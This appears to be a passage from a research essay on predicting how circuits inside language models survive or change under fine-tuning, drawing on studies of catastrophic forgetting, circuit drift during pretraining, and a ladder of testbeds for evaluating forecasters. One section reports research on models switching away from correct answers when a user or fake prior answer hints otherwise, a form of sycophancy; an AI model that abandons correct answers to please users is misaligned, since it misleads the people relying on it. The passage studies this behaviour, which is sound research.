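Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using science questions as the new task. They found each model's circuit by learning which attention heads to swap between pairs of chemistry questions so that the answer changed as intended. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, slightly more than half the total.

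The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the heads in the original circuit, while the reinforcement learning model's circuit had 296 and included 68%. The gap in how much of the original circuit was kept widened as the models got better at the new task. Among the models that scored highest on that task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than the supervised ones.

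These overlaps should be compared with chance, because circuits that cover half of the model will overlap a lot anyway. A random set of 265 heads, the size of the supervised circuit, would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296, the size of the reinforcement learning circuit, would include 51%. The supervised overlap is 6 points above chance, compared with 17 for reinforcement learning. About 5 points of the 16-point difference between the two overlaps come from the size of the circuits. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also don't show how much two searches of the same model would agree, so the low supervised overlap might mean that the circuit changed almost completely or that the search is unreliable.

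The researchers also fine-tuned the model with supervision first and then continued from that model with reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't between two separate routes from the same start. In one run, the share of the starting circuit rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second epochs of reinforcement learning, which they interpret as a partial recovery. If so, the result is closer to reverse fine-tuning than to gentle first-time training. The starting model had also been through instruction training.

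This study found almost no relationship, under either kind of training, between how much a head mattered to the starting model and how much it changed. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of the original circuit than the other trained model did, even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's. Forecasters therefore face the same problem in natural models as they do with models of equal accuracy, because outputs are a poor guide to which mechanism survived.

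### Hints that sway the answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied why models abandon correct answers and tracked this behaviour through several stages of training. Their results most resemble those from the testbed models. They used four kinds of misleading hint, such as a user's guess or a fake earlier answer. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the activations they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Most pretrained models already followed hints when the prompt was plain text, so the behaviour did not begin with fine-tuning.

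The pretrained models rarely switched answers in chat format, but only because they rarely answered correctly in that format. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model switched answers at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the same eight heads undid 54% to 73% of these switches.

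Jain and colleagues found the reverse when three different tokens meant "count". Fine-tuning with one token destroyed the model's original ability to count with that token but left it intact for the others. In both cases, the circuit survived, but fine-tuning changed the conditions under which the model used it. In the Llama result, unlike in the counting experiments, the training data had nothing to do with the behaviour that changed. An evaluator could reproduce this in a testbed by pretraining a model on two prompt formats, teaching it to count in only one, and fine-tuning it on an unrelated task in the other. Forecasters would predict whether counting appears in the second format.

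The final reinforcement learning stage made models more responsive to hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, across two families of models. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights had barely changed. Swapping attention patterns between the versions before and after this stage accounted for most of the change, which suggests that the training adjusted where an existing circuit attends. This agrees with Rojas Nunez and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves circuits, although the two studies measured different things. The circuit played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing from a list, so the pattern may not hold for everything people call sycophancy.

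The input format also affects the measurement taken before fine-tuning. When the researchers compared pretrained and fine-tuned models in chat format, fine-tuning seemed to increase switching in four of six models. In plain text, which both versions can process, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four. A compiled counter receives the same kind of input before and after fine-tuning, so this error can't occur.

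### A starting circuit that keeps moving

A forecast needs a fixed starting circuit. The compiler sets that circuit in a compiled model, but in a language model it depends on when the forecaster examines the model.

In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani's circuit for indirect object identification was necessary for 50% to 70% of performance during the first stage of pretraining, but for only 9% to 13% after a short second stage. They examined two second-stage runs, each on about 51 billion tokens of curated data, roughly 1% of the 4 trillion tokens in the first stage. The second stage also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 38% to 98% and on addition from 2% to 37%. It was much like fine-tuning, since it was a short run on selected data with a falling learning rate, and it apparently removed most of the circuit's importance. This is a reason not to conclude from the Llama and GPT-2 studies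 that fine-tuning always strengthens circuits.

The circuit may have changed less than these figures suggest. Li and Subramani define necessity as the extra damage from removing the circuit rather than a random set of components, so it can fall either because the circuit matters less or because random removals do more harm. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and removing a few random ones already reduced its accuracy a lot. Patching the circuit directly, before and after the second stage, would help separate these explanations.

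Circuits also became less consistent across examples during pretraining. In the first 32 billion tokens, the components that appeared in at least 95% of a task's examples covered 44% to 67% of a typical example's circuit. After the second stage, they covered 7% for indirect object identification. An evaluator who found one circuit for that task at that point would be describing what a small set of components does on most examples, while much of the computation varied between examples.

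A forecaster has to name the exact checkpoint that fine-tuning starts from and find the circuit in that checkpoint. Circuits from a paper about an earlier checkpoint, or about a different version of the model, may not describe it. Where checkpoints are public, measuring the circuit at several of them gives a rough idea of how much it changes without any new task. If it changes as much over the last 1% of pretraining as it does during fine-tuning, the evaluator can't be very confident that the new task caused the change during fine-tuning.

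### A ladder from compiled to natural models

The transfer argument goes from testbeds to language models in one large step. An evaluator can divide it into smaller steps, each covering only some of the differences between the two.

| Model | What the evaluator knows about the circuit | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | Every weight | The forecaster can work out which changes to a known program are easy to learn |
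| SIIT model | Which heads and MLPs run each step | Its success doesn't depend on the oddities of compiled weights |
| Small network with ordinary training | A discovered circuit that passed named tests | It can handle circuits that training chose, including spare and redundant parts |
| Program injected into GPT-2 | Which directions should hold the program's variables | It can handle a circuit surrounded by a language model's other abilities |
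| Well-studied behaviour in a small language model | A discovered circuit, probably incomplete | It can work from an imperfect description of the start |
| Larger language model under a developer's own training | Mostly the results of interventions | It works for that kind of model, task and training |

Passing at one level is a reason to try the next, but only the last level gives direct evidence about the models people use. Passing on compiled models alone should increase confidence that the method works on language models only slightly. Passing at every level with the same frozen method is much stronger evidence, because the differences between levels give the method several chances to fail. Retuning the method at each level would remove most of this value.

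Failures become harder to interpret further down the table. If a forecaster does well on SIIT models and badly on GPT-2, the forecaster may have reached its limit or the labels may be wrong. To help with this, forecasters could predict the results of interventions as well as labels. For example, before someone fine-tunes Llama-7B on a new dataset, a forecaster could predict the accuracy of the 72 entity-tracking heads when they run alone in the new model. Checking this prediction doesn't require deciding what counts as the same circuit. The heads' accuracy was 73% in the LoRA arithmetic model, but that result is now public, so a fair test needs a new training run.

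Evaluators can score predictions about the result of a particular intervention directly on language models, without any transfer argument. If the only goal is to make such predictions, testbeds are useful mainly for practice and for finding out why a method fails. The stronger claim that the old circuit still produces the answer needs a transfer argument, because nobody can yet check the label as thoroughly in a language model as in a counter.
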